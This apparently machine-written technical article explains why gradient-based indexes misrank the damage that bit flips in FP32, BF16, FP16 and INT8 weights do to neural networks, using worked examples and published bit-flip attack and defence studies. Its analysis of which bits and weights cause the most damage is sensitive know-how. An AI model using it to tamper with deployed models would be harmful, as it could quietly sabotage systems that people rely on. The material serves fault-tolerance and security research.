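# Why gradients misjudge the effect of bit flips and other large weight changes in neural networks

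## How weights are stored and how far one flipped bit moves them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. An image classifier may have a few million weights, and a large language model has billions. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring its errors with a single number called the loss (lower is better), and moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. To find that direction, it computes the gradient, g, for each weight, which is the slope of the loss at the weight's current value. If g is 0.2, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.0002.

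A computer stores each trained weight in memory as a row of bits, usually 8, 16 or 32. A bit flip changes one of those bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Radiation and failing memory cells cause accidental flips. *UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) cites a production study that counted 75.1 million memory errors in eight months across 250,000 servers. People can also cause flips deliberately by tampering with the memory or the files that hold a model.

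Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, state a general form of the problem of finding the single bit flip that most raises a trained network's loss. They write all the network's weights as one string of B bits. A k-bit flip inverts the bits at k distinct positions in the string, and the problem is to find the smallest k, and the positions, that raise the expected loss most. For k = 1, one can always find the answer by flipping each bit in turn in a copy of the model and measuring the loss. Each such trial is called a fault injection. But a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so at one second per trial the search would take about 4,000 years.

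A vulnerability index is a score meant to rank weights or bits by the damage a flip would do, and it must be quick enough to compute for every one of them. The gradient g is an obvious ingredient, since training software already computes it for all the weights at once. The perturbation δ is the new value of a weight minus its old value. If the loss were linear in that weight, a flip would change the loss by exactly g·δ, and this product is the first-order estimate. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) ranks weights by a product of this kind, while Galil and colleagues start from the absolute size of the weight and use no gradient. Judging any such ranking also requires a measure of harm. A common one is the relative accuracy drop, the accuracy lost after a flip divided by the accuracy before it, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent counts as 0.25.

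An index can be useful because some flips do far more harm than others. When Galil and colleagues reversed the signs of randomly chosen weights in image classifiers, many architectures showed no consistent loss of accuracy even after 100,000 flips. But two well-chosen sign flips removed nearly all of one standard classifier's accuracy.

We can calculate δ, one factor of the first-order estimate, from the weight's value, the position of the flipped bit and the number format, without knowing what the network does.

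### Four ways to store a weight

Floating-point formats are scientific notation in base two. In the 32-bit format, FP32, a stored number has the value

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent field read as a whole number from 0 to 255, and m is the mantissa, the binary digits after the point. The 1 before the point takes no storage, because every normal number has it. Subtracting 127, the bias, lets a field with no sign of its own stand for negative powers of two, which small numbers need.

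FP32 has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, and its largest finite value is about 3.4×10^38. BF16 keeps the sign bit and all 8 exponent bits but cuts the mantissa to 7 bits, so it covers practically the same range in much coarser steps. FP16 also has 16 bits, but uses 5 for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa. Its exponent bias is 15 and its largest value is 65,504. *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017) points out that even this limit is far above the weights of any network. In all three formats, a flip can therefore move a weight into a large range of values that trained weights never use.

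Two exponent patterns have special meanings. All zeros represents zero or a subnormal number, which is too small for the usual formula. All ones represents infinity if the mantissa is zero, and otherwise NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result.

An INT8 weight is an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale that many weights share, often all the weights in a layer. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) describes the usual conversion, which divides the real weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, and adds a second shared number, the zero-point. The zero-point shifts all the weights together, so it doesn't affect how far a flip moves one of them. The integer is in two's complement, so the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. People call the top bit the sign bit because it is 1 for negative numbers and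 0 otherwise, but flipping it changes the integer by 128, whereas flipping the sign bit of a floating-point number negates the number.

### The weight 0.5 in each format

A weight of 0.5 equals 1.0 × 2^−1, so FP32 stores it with a sign bit of 0, an exponent field of 126 (01111110) and a mantissa field of zeros. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight to −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent field, which becomes 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7×10^38. Flipping the lowest exponent bit adds 1 to the field and doubles the weight to 1.0. Flipping the top mantissa bit, which is worth one half, changes the weight from 1.0 × 2^−1 to 1.5 × 2^−1, or 0.75.

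The other six exponent bits of 0.5 are 1, so flipping any one of them lowers the exponent and shrinks the weight. The smallest reduction leaves the weight at 0.125. Flipping the bit worth 64 reduces it to 2.7×10^−20, which is effectively zero, but the perturbation is still only about −0.5.

| Bit that flips | FP32 | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7×10^38 | 1.7×10^38 | 32,768 |
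| Second exponent bit | 2.7×10^−20 | 2.7×10^−20 | 0.00195 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 | 0.5039 | 0.500488 |

BF16 has the same exponent field as FP32, so the same flip takes 0.5 to 2^127. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on memory protection, opens with this jump. In FP16, the exponent field of 0.5 is 01110, or 14. Flipping the top bit, which is worth only 16, raises the field to 30 and the weight to 32,768, as Guo and colleagues also calculate. That is huge for a weight, but about 5×10^33 times smaller than the FP32 result.

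For INT8, suppose the scale is 1/127, so the integers cover the range from about −1 to 1. Dividing 0.5 by the scale gives 63.5, which rounds to 64 (01000000), so the network uses 64/127, or 0.504. Flipping the sign bit subtracts 128, which gives −64 and a weight of −0.504. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes the weight to zero, flipping the bit worth 32 changes it to 0.756, and flipping the lowest bit moves it one step, to 0.512. No single flip can move the weight by more than 128 steps.

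### Rules for the size of the change

Lowery (2013), in *Relative error due to a single bit-flip in floating-point arithmetic*, proved exact rules for 64-bit numbers. They carry over to the shorter formats, which differ only in the widths of the fields. For a normal floating-point weight w:

- A sign flip gives δ = −2w.
- A flip of the k-th mantissa bit, counting from the top, changes the weight by at most 2^−k of its size. The worst case, at the top bit, is one half.
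- A flip of exponent bit j, counting from 0 at the bottom, multiplies the weight by 2^(2^j) if the bit goes from 0 to 1, and divides it by the same number if the bit goes from 1 to 0.

Because of the double power in the exponent rule, flipping a top exponent bit changes a weight far more than flipping a bottom one. Flipping bit 0 doubles or halves the weight, and flipping bit 3 changes it by a factor of 256. Bit 7, the top exponent bit in FP32 and BF16, changes it by a factor of 2^128, or about 3.4×10^38. In FP16 the top exponent bit is bit 4, and the factor is 2^16, or 65,536. A flip from 1 to 0 can at most remove the whole weight, so |δ| never exceeds |w|, while a flip from 0 to 1 can multiply the weight by any of these factors.

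Most bits in a long format are mantissa bits. Lowery calculates that more than half of random single-bit flips in a 64-bit number change it by less than one part in a million. Such small changes are less likely in the shorter formats, where the exponent takes up a larger share of the bits: a quarter in FP32, five sixteenths in FP16 and half in BF16.

Flipping an exponent bit enlarges the weight if the bit is 0 and shrinks it if the bit is 1. The top exponent bit is 0 whenever the weight lies between −2 and 2, which in practice covers nearly every trained weight, so flipping that bit nearly always enlarges the weight. Hassan and Rehman averaged each bit position over all the weights of three image classifiers and found that the weights cluster around zero and that the highest exponent bits hardly vary from weight to weight. Research on model compression has also found that exponents vary little.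 *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on shrinking language models, found only about 40 of the 256 possible exponent values in their BF16 weights, and *LCT* (2026) found that 9 to 11 of the values account for at least 99 per cent of the weights in each group it examined.

*Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) found that the next two exponent bits, by contrast, were almost always 1 in a ResNet-18 image classifier, so flipping one shrinks the weight almost to zero. When the paper tested the two directions separately, flips from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy very sharply, while flips from 1 to 0 made little difference.

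If a weight is smaller than 2 in size, its top exponent bit is 0. Flipping any other exponent bit leaves the top one at 0, so the new weight is also smaller than 2. Only a flip of the top exponent bit can push such a weight past 2, so all the astronomical values come from that bit. Flips of the lower exponent bits can still matter a good deal, for example when a weight jumps from 0.00001 to 0.7.

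### Weights of 1 and above

The factor of 2^128 has exceptions among the larger weights. Every FP32 weight from 1 up to, but not including, 2 has an exponent field of 127, or 01111111. Flipping the top bit makes the field all ones, the pattern for infinity and NaN. A weight of exactly 1.0 has a mantissa of zero and becomes infinite. Any other weight in this range becomes NaN, including 1.5, for which *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) incorrectly gives about 3.1×10^38. The same thing happens in BF16 and in FP16, where weights in this range have the exponent field 01111.

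For weights of 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, and a flip clears it. The weight 2.0 has the exponent field 10000000 and a mantissa of zero, so it becomes exactly 0. The weight 3.0 becomes a subnormal number of about 6×10^−39, and 4.0 becomes about 10^−38. In each case the flip in effect sets the weight to zero, so δ is −w. The same is true of negative weights, with the signs reversed.

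So the size of the change at this bit does not follow the size of the weight. A weight of 0.01 moves by 3×10^36 and a weight of 0.5 by 10^38. A weight of 1.5 becomes NaN, so its δ is undefined. A weight of 3 moves by −3. A weight of exactly 0, common in models whose small weights have been pruned, becomes 2.0, because the flip sets the exponent field to 128 and the mantissa is zero.

Infinity and NaN also make damage harder to measure. *ATTNChecker* (2024) explains that, when faults occur during training, these values pass through later calculations, and very large finite values can combine into infinite ones. For example, if a bit flip turns a weight of 0.5 into 1.7×10^38, multiplying it by an input of 2 overflows FP32. Once NaN reaches the output, the loss is undefined, and an experimenter has to decide how to count such cases before including them in a ranking by damage.

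### Equal steps in INT8

Flipping the sign bit of an INT8 weight moves the stored integer by 128 steps, down if it was zero or positive and up if it was negative. A stored 10 becomes −118, and a stored −10 becomes 118. In the example, 64 became −64 only because 64 is half of 128. Weights with the same scale all move by the same amount, which is 1.008 for a scale of 1/127.

A change of 128 is small beside 10^38, but it is large for most 8-bit weights. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019) reports that in several popular 8-bit image classifiers, more than 99 per cent of the weights have stored integers below 64 in absolute value. Adding 128 to the negative ones, or subtracting it from the others, gives each an absolute value above 64, which puts it among the largest one per cent. A weight near zero, which had almost no effect on the output, becomes about as large as the largest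 weight in its group.

Within one INT8 group, flipping a given bit produces a δ of the same size for every weight, so the ranking of weights depends only on how sensitive the loss is to each one. In floating point, by contrast, a sign flip moves a weight of 0.8 eighty times as far as a weight of 0.01. Across INT8 groups with different scales, the size of δ is proportional to the scale.

INT8 models also contain floating-point numbers. The shared scale is usually one, and a flip in its exponent rescales every weight in the group. Random flips rarely hit the shared numbers, because they take up so few bits. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point, the scale and zero-point account for about five in a million of the bits. Quantization software may also leave some small sets of parameters in floating point, as Guo and colleagues note of one widely used library.

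### The average error over all bits

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, turned these rules into an expected error. They take one neuron, which multiplies inputs xᵢ by weights wᵢ and adds up the products to get y, and they let every stored bit flip independently with probability p. Write wᵢ′ for the weight afterwards, Γᵢ for its mean, Ωᵢ for the mean of its square, and y′ for the new output. Then the expected squared error is

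E[(y′ − y)²] = Σ xᵢ²(Ωᵢ − Γᵢ²) + (Σ xᵢ(Γᵢ − wᵢ))²

The first sum measures the scatter that the flips introduce and the second term their systematic push in one direction. So far this is the ordinary split of a squared error into variance and bias, and it would hold for any independent disturbance of the weights. The formats enter through Γ and Ω. Because the bits flip independently, each of these is a product of a sign part, a mantissa part and an exponent part. The sign part never exceeds 1 in size. The mantissa part stays bounded too, since 1.m lies between 1 and 2 whatever happens to m. The exponent part of the mean is

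2^(e − 127) × Π [(1 − p) + p·2^(±2^j)]

with one bracket for each exponent bit j, and with a plus sign if the bit is now 0 and a minus sign if it is 1. A flipped exponent bit thus contributes a factor of 2^(±2^j) to the error, the same factor as in the rule for a single flip. In the mean square the factor itself is squared, and for a format with E exponent bits the worst case grows like 2^(2^E).

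For a weight of 0.5, nearly all of this error comes from the top exponent bit. With a single input of 1 and a very small p, the formula gives an expected squared error of roughly p times the sum of δ² over all the bits. In FP32, the top exponent bit contributes 2.9×10^76 to that sum, and the other 31 bits together contribute about 2.7. The corresponding theorem for 8-bit integers gives a sum of 21,845 squared steps, or about 1.35 at a scale of 1/127. Without the top exponent bit, the FP32 weight's expected squared error would therefore be only about twice that of the INT8 weight.

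Bacellar and colleagues rank the formats accordingly, with plain integers most resilient, then integers with a shared scale, then floating point. The ranking is sound for the quantity they compute, but that quantity has limits. They say the growth rate is a worst-case bound, not a general law for every weight. They leave infinity and NaN out of the average, so the formula omits the effect of flipping the top exponent bit of a weight between 1 and 2. Treating flips as independent is also a simplification, because real memory faults can flip neighbouring bits together. Finally, one bit in 32 dominates the average by 76 orders of magnitude, so the average is almost no guide to the effect of a typical flip.

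Hardware experiments support the same ordering of the formats, but less clearly. Breier and colleagues stored four image classifiers on a memory chip in several formats and disturbed the chip with electromagnetic pulses. The floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy after a single pulse, while the 8-bit version of the largest network kept about 70 per cent. Breier and colleagues attribute the collapse to corrupted exponent fields that produced NaN values. Because one pulse corrupts many bits, the experiment tests the formats under heavy damage rather than under a single flip.

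Evidence on single bit positions comes mainly from language models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected faults into FP16 computations and found that one model scored 62.79 on a question-answering test when the top exponent bit flipped, and at least 80.46 when any other bit flipped. Ko and colleagues randomly flipped bits in a BF16 language model with a billion weights, restricting the flips to one bit position at a time. Flips in the sign and mantissa had little effect until they hit about one value in 100,000. When only the top exponent bit could flip, an average of 1.5 flips per trial reduced 10 of 100 trials to near guessing.

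That is roughly one collapse for every fifteen flips. Nearly all of these flips must have hit activations, the temporary numbers that pass between layers, because activations outnumbered weights by about 156 to 1 in this experiment. A stored weight is used in every later computation, so the rate for weights could well be higher. But even at the most dangerous bit position in the format, most flips did not make the model collapse, and the size of δ alone cannot identify the ones that do.

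## Where the gradient estimate breaks

The first-order estimate g·δ uses a single slope, the one at the weight's present value. The true change in loss depends on the slope at every value between the old weight and the new one. If a weight moves from w to w + δ and the loss stays finite and continuous on the way, then

ΔL = δ × (the average gradient between w and w + δ)

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to one weight. The average is ∫ g(w + tδ) dt, with t running from 0 at the old value to 1 at the new one. The identity also holds for the sudden jump caused by a bit flip, because the loss at the old and new values doesn't depend on how the weight gets from one to the other. It is undefined for flips that produce infinity or NaN, because no finite path leads to those values.

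The first-order estimate uses the gradient at w instead of the average gradient between w and w + δ. The two are equal if the loss is linear over that interval, and otherwise only by coincidence.

The gradient estimate's errors matter even in ordinary training, where each step moves the weights very little. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained small image classifiers in nine combinations of task, network and training algorithm, and added up the first-order estimates for all the steps. The sum always exaggerated the fall in loss, by between 75 and about 4,250 per cent. They then averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step in the ratio 1:4:1, and subdivided the step wherever the error was still too large. This kept the total error to at most 0.27 per cent. Lan and colleagues connect the consistent first-order overestimate with loss surfaces that mostly curve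 upwards.

Averaging gradients along the path to the flipped weight is of little use for ranking bit flips. The last point in the average is the flipped weight, and running the network there to get a gradient already gives the loss that the average was meant to estimate. An index for billions of weights can only use information available at w, before any flip.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

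Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose that between w and w + δ its size never exceeds some number M. Once the weight has moved a distance s, the gradient can differ from g by at most M·s. Adding up these differences from 0 to |δ| gives a limit on the error:

|ΔL − g·δ| ≤ Mδ²/2

*A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) gives the exact error for a step that moves all the weights at once. For a single weight, the error reduces to δ² ∫ (1 − t) H(w + tδ) dt, where H is the curvature at each point. The factor 1 − t is the fraction of the step that remains. Curvature near the start counts most because it changes the slope for the rest of the step. Replacing H by its largest possible size M gives the bound above.

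Doubling the perturbation doubles the estimate and quadruples the bound on its error. The two are equal at

|δ| = 2|g|/M

At any shorter distance, the estimate is guaranteed to have the right sign, so a predicted rise in loss is a real rise. To guarantee an error below 10 per cent of the estimate, δ has to stay within a tenth of this distance. Beyond the full distance, the estimate may still be good, but the bound no longer guarantees even its sign.

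Training tends to shrink this safe distance, because it drives g towards zero and need not reduce M. Suppose half the training examples push a weight up and the other half push it down equally hard. Their slopes cancel, but their curvatures add together if they all bend upwards. The gradient and the safe distance are then both zero, so any flip lies outside the safe distance. The exception is a network that already gets every example right with great confidence, where the slope and curvature can fade together and the safe distance need not shrink.

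One common measure of damage is divergence, which measures how far the altered model's output probabilities are from the original's. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of this kind. The divergence is zero for the unaltered model and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. The first-order estimate is therefore zero for every possible flip, and the leading term grows with δ². Any ranking of flips by this measure has to start from curvature, which second-order estimates supply.

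First-order estimates are often more reliable for small weight changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) notes that such estimates have poor guarantees, but found little difference between first-order and second-order values for neighbouring snapshots of a model in training. Ruscio and colleagues trained small language models on a new task and measured how individual training steps changed the loss on an old one. In their main sample, 87 of 96 measurements passed the numerical checks, and 19 of those were rises of more than 0.05. The first-order estimate came to more than three quarters of the rise in 17 cases. In the other two, curvature supplied about 30 and 50 per cent of it. In a separate experiment, however, they highlight a step where the estimate was a fall of 0.130 but the loss rose by 0.288.

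The learning rates in the main experiment were at most 8×10^−5, which is roughly the furthest the training algorithm moves any one weight in a step. Flipping the sign bit of a weight of 0.02 moves it by 0.04, or 500 times as far. But a bit flip changes only one weight, while a training step changes millions together, so the success rate of 17 in 19 does not show whether the gradient estimate would be more or less reliable for bit flips.

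### Ranking by the gradient alone

A logistic unit is a classifier simple enough to calculate exactly. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get z, and converts z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the answer is "yes". If the right answer is "yes", the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero when z is large and positive.

Suppose the inputs are 3 and 1 and the weights are 0.1 and 2. Then z is 0.3 + 2 = 2.3, the probability p of the right answer is 0.909, and the loss is 0.096. Each weight's gradient is its input times −(1 − p), which is −0.273 for the weight of 0.1 and −0.091 for the weight of 2. Both gradients are negative because raising either weight would make the right answer more likely.

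| | Weight 0.1 (input 3) | Weight 2 (input 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.273 | 0.091 |
| Size of δ for a sign flip | 0.2 | 4 |
| First-order estimate of the rise in loss | 0.055 | 0.364 |
| Actual rise in loss | 0.072 | 1.772 |

The weight of 0.1 has a |g| three times as large as the weight of 2, but flipping the sign of the weight of 2 does almost 25 times as much damage. The loss curve for the weight of 2 is less steep at the start, but the flip moves that weight twenty times as far. Multiplying |g| by |δ| ranks the two weights correctly, though the estimate for the weight of 2 is still almost five times too small.

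Some published methods nevertheless rank weights by gradient alone. *ObfusBFA* (2025), which proposes a defence, lists the weights with the largest gradients as vulnerable. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines the gradient as sensitivity to small perturbations, but uses its size to sort parameters into high- and low-influence groups for flips that may be large. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024) identifies the flaw for floating-point weights. A search that first picks the weights with the largest gradients and then looks for the worst bit inside them can miss a far more damaging bit in a weight with a modest gradient.

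Judging a flip only by the size of the weight change δ is no better than judging it only by the gradient g. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) argues that sign flips cannot do severe damage because they change a typical weight by at most two. But Galil and colleagues removed nearly all of a classifier's accuracy with two sign flips.

### Slopes that change along the way

In the second column of the table, the estimate is only 0.364 even with δ included, while the loss rises by 1.772. The estimate is too low because the slope changes as the weight moves from 2 to −2. The size of the slope is 0.091 at the start, 0.426 when the weight passes zero, and 0.846 at the end. The first-order estimate multiplies the starting slope, which is the smallest on the path, by the full distance of 4. The average slope is 0.443, and multiplying that by 4 gives the actual rise of 1.772, as the identity requires.

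Averaging the three slopes with weights of 1, 4 and 1, as Lan and colleagues do, gives a rise of 1.759, within one per cent of the true rise. But the third slope is computed on the network with the sign bit already flipped.

A logistic loss is nearly flat where the unit is confidently right and steep where it is confidently wrong. A well-trained classifier is confidently right about most of its examples, so a harmful flip usually starts on the flat part and ends on the steep part. Because this loss always curves upwards, it never falls below its tangents, so the first-order estimate never overstates a rise. A deep network's loss can curve either way, so the estimate can overstate a rise there.

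The error bound is consistent with the results of the two sign flips. For a logistic unit, the curvature with respect to a weight is at most a quarter of the squared input, so M is 2.25 for the weight of 0.1 and 0.25 for the weight of 2. The corresponding safe distances are 0.24 and 0.73. Flipping the sign of the first weight moves it by 0.2, just within its safe distance, while flipping the second moves it by 4, more than five times its safe distance. The bounds on the error are 0.045 and 2, and the actual errors are 0.018 and 1.41.

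These safe distances are inversely proportional to the inputs. The gradient is proportional to the input and the curvature to its square, so tripling the input cuts 2|g|/M to a third. The same relation holds approximately inside larger networks. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) explains that in a linear layer, a weight change of any size alters the layer's output by exactly the input times the change. All the nonlinearity comes after that step and depends on how far the output has moved. In one language model, *Rotated Robustness* found an input channel with values of about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. All else being equal, a weight on that channel would have a gradient thirty times as large as a weight whose input is 0.2, and a safe distance one-thirtieth as long, so the estimate would be least reliable at one of the weights it ranks highest.

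The ranking of parameters by their effect can also depend on how much they are changed. Raghapur and Stamp (2026) observed this in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations*, though in hidden Markov models, which are statistical models built from tables of probabilities, and not in neural networks. They scaled individual probabilities up and down by between 5 and 75 per cent and recorded the change in the model's score. Among the most sensitive probabilities, the effects were similar for changes of up to 20 per cent and far apart at 50 and 75 per cent. The effects did not grow in proportion to the change, which a straight-line estimate cannot reproduce. The spread alone would be weak evidence against such an estimate, because straight lines with different slopes also spread apart.

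In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested flips in a more realistic setting, a driver-assistance network connected to a driving simulator. They dismiss the raw gradient as measuring only local sensitivity, and score each weight by (g·w)². For a sign flip, δ is −2w, so this score ranks sign flips in the same order as |g·δ|. As a baseline, they reversed the signs of two weights drawn at random from the 20 with the highest scores, at a random moment in the drive. The car came dangerously close to the vehicle ahead in 3 per cent of simulated drives, compared with none without a fault, and left its lane in 1 per cent of drives either way. When they drew the two weights from the top 50, both rates were the same as without a fault.

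The paper's own method took the top 100 weights by the same score, flipped their bits one at a time and measured the effect on the planned path. It produced the two hazards in 31 and 68 per cent of drives. Comparing this with the sign flips shows that flips with very high first-order estimates can be nearly harmless in use. The comparison does not isolate the error in the gradient, because this search could flip exponent bits as well as sign bits, and it chose flips for their effect on acceleration or steering, whereas the score measured general accuracy.

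### Units that switch on

Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With an input of 1, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −1, the total is −0.5, so the output is 0. Raising or lowering the weight slightly leaves the output at 0, so the gradient, the curvature and all higher derivatives with respect to the weight are zero.

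If the unit stores its weight in FP16, flipping the top exponent bit changes 0.5 to 32,768. The total becomes 32,767 and the unit switches on. If its output feeds the logistic unit of the earlier example through a weight of −0.01, z drops from 2.3 to about −325 and the loss rises from 0.096 to about 325. The first-order estimate of this rise is zero, and adding higher-order terms doesn't help because they are all zero too.

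Flipping any one of the other 15 bits of this weight leaves the weight at 1 or below, so the total stays at zero or less and the output doesn't change. The gradient's estimate of zero is exactly right for these 15 flips, but it misses the only flip that does any harm.

The bound Mδ²/2 does not apply here, because the slope jumps at the point where the unit switches on, and no finite M can limit its rate of change there. The path identity still holds, because the loss is continuous at that point. If the slope jumps by J after the weight has moved a distance s, then by this identity the jump adds J·(|δ| − s) to the error of the first-order estimate. For the output of the ReLU in the example, J is 1, s is 0.5 and |δ| is 32,767.5, which gives the 32,767 found above.

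In practice, the gradient is an average over a batch of examples, and it is exactly zero only if the unit is off for all of them. But if a unit is active for one input in a thousand, only that input contributes to the gradient, while a large flip can switch the unit on for the other 999. Levy and colleagues compute their gradients from 128 examples, so a unit that rarely fires may well be off for all of them.

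The changed weight need not belong to the inactive unit. A large change anywhere in the network alters the inputs of many later units, turning some on and others off. If a network consists only of linear layers and ReLUs, its output is a piecewise linear function of any one weight, and the gradient is the slope of the segment that contains the weight's current value. Many language models use smooth variants of the ReLU, whose slope changes gradually, and M is then finite. But a strongly inactive unit still starts with a slope very close to zero, so the gradient can still miss the effect of a change large enough to activate it.

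### Outputs that saturate

The gradient estimate was too low in the cases above, but it can also be far too high, because it follows a straight line while outputs and losses often have limits.

In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of the logistic unit's first weight changes the weight from 0.1 to about 6,552. The gradient is −0.273, so the first-order estimate is that the loss will fall by about 1,791. But the loss starts at 0.096 and cannot go below zero, so it can fall by at most 0.096.

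The same flip in the second weight does harm. Clearing the top exponent bit of any weight of exactly 2 sets it to zero, which here lowers the probability of the right answer and raises the loss by 0.459. The gradient estimate was a rise of 0.182. Ranking flips by |g·δ| therefore gives the flip that slightly helps on this example a score almost ten thousand times that of the harmful flip.

Keeping the sign of g·δ would correct that order, but it can produce a worse mistake when there is more than one example. A second example, with inputs 1 and −2 and the right answer "no", shows how. Before any flip, z is −3.9 for this example, so the unit is confidently right, with a loss of 0.02. The gradient of that loss with respect to the first weight is +0.020. Averaged over the two examples, the gradient is −0.127, so the estimated effect of flipping the top exponent bit is to lower the average loss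 by about 830. The flip actually lowers the loss on the first example by 0.096 and raises it on the second by about 6,548, because the weight becomes so large that the unit answers "yes" to both. The average loss rises by about 3,274.

In this case, the gradient was dominated by an example whose loss could barely fall any further. This kind of loss can always rise but cannot fall below zero, and the linear estimate treats both directions alike. Guo and colleagues exclude flips of this size by ranking only those that keep a weight within the range of values already present in its layer. They do this to make the change hard to notice, but it also limits how far the estimate has to extrapolate from the current weight.

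Gradients recomputed after a flip that saturates the output may carry no information. In the logistic example with "yes" as the right answer, z becomes about 19,656 + 2, and 1 − p is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, which makes both gradients exactly zero. Levy and colleagues report something similar in image classifiers. After they flipped the top exponent bits of some weights, the gradients of the other weights became zero, which is why they did not repeat the search after each round of flips. They do not say whether saturated outputs or switched-off units caused this.

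Accuracy also saturates, because a network can get each example wrong only once. Levy and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of each weight in a small classifier of handwritten digits, one at a time, to measure the effect, and then flipped the most damaging bits together. The relative accuracy drop was 0.88 for a single flip, 0.97 for 35 flips and 0.89 for 140. With ten digits to choose from, random guessing corresponds to a drop of about 0.9, so the first flip had already reduced accuracy almost to chance. The smaller drop at 140 flips than at 35 also means that some flips partly undid the effects of others. Adding up separate estimates for each flip, even accurate ones, would have given a total that kept growing.

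Normalisation layers inside the network limit how much a large change can alter the next layer's input. They rescale the numbers passing between layers to a standard size, and most modern networks contain them. A common version divides each number in a list by the root mean square of the whole list. The list (1, 1, −1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so it passes through unchanged. If a flipped bit in an earlier layer adds 10^3 to the first number, the root mean square rises to about 500.5 and the list becomes (2.000, 0.002, −0.002, 0.002) after the division. If the flip adds 10^6 instead, the first number is again 2.000 and the other three are about 0.000002 in size, so the next layer receives almost the same list even though the change was a thousand times larger.

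Before either flip, the slope of the first output with respect to the first number is 0.75, so the first-order estimates of the change in that output are 750 and 750,000. The actual change is 1 in both cases, because no number in a list of n can exceed √n after this kind of normalisation. Both flips still do damage, because they shrink the other three outputs to almost zero. The damage is about the same for each, but an index that multiplies by δ gives one flip a score a thousand times higher than the other.

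The equivalence ends when the arithmetic overflows. The layer squares its inputs, and in FP32 the square of anything above about 1.8×10^19 becomes infinite. A change of 10^38 can therefore have quite different effects from a change of 10^6.

### Where the gradient is a good guide

The first-order estimate works well for small mantissa flips. Flipping the seventh-highest mantissa bit, or any lower one, changes the weight by less than one per cent. In the logistic example, flipping the lowest FP16 mantissa bit of the weight of 2 changes it by 0.002, and the estimated change in loss is correct to within 0.1 per cent. The estimate is less accurate for the top mantissa bit. Flipping that bit raises the weight from 2 to 3 and lowers the loss by 0.059, but the estimated fall is 0.091.

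Gradients are most accurate for small flips, but these flips rarely matter. Raghapur and Stamp inverted the lowest bits of FP32 numbers in two traditional models. In a hidden Markov model they changed the emission probabilities, which give the chance of each observation in each hidden state, and in a linear classifier they changed every weight. The accuracy of both models stayed stable until more than 20 bits per parameter were inverted. Inverting the lowest 20 bits changes a number by at most an eighth, and accuracy fell sharply only at about 23 to 25 bits, where the inversion reaches the exponent. Neither model is a neural network, and stable accuracy does not show that an estimate of the loss is precise. Still, the result suggests that a protection scheme can most easily ignore the flips for which gradients are most accurate.

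The gradient is more likely to be useful for the sign bit of INT8 weights, which does matter. Flipping this bit moves all weights with the same scale by the same distance, so ranking them by |g| gives the same order as ranking them by |g·δ|. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) uses one scale for each layer, so the two orders agree within every layer of its models.

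In the logistic unit, the number format changes which sign-bit flip raises the loss more. Suppose the unit stores its two weights as 8-bit integers with a shared scale of 2/127. The weight of 0.1 becomes the integer 6, and the weight of 2 becomes 127. Flipping the sign bit subtracts 128 from either integer, which lowers the weight by 2.016. The loss rises by 3.69 for the first weight and by 0.47 for the second. This order matches the ranking by |g| and is the reverse of the order for floating-point sign flips. The first-order estimates, 0.56 and 0.19, are still too small.

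|g| and |g·δ| rank weights in the same order only within a group that shares a scale. If one layer has a scale of 0.001 and another has a scale of 0.008, a sign-bit flip moves a weight by 0.128 in the first layer and by 1.024 in the second. A weight in the second layer with a quarter of the gradient of a weight in the first then has twice the first-order estimate, in absolute value. The flip also lowers positive weights and raises negative ones, so the estimated change in loss is negative for some of the weights with the largest |g|.

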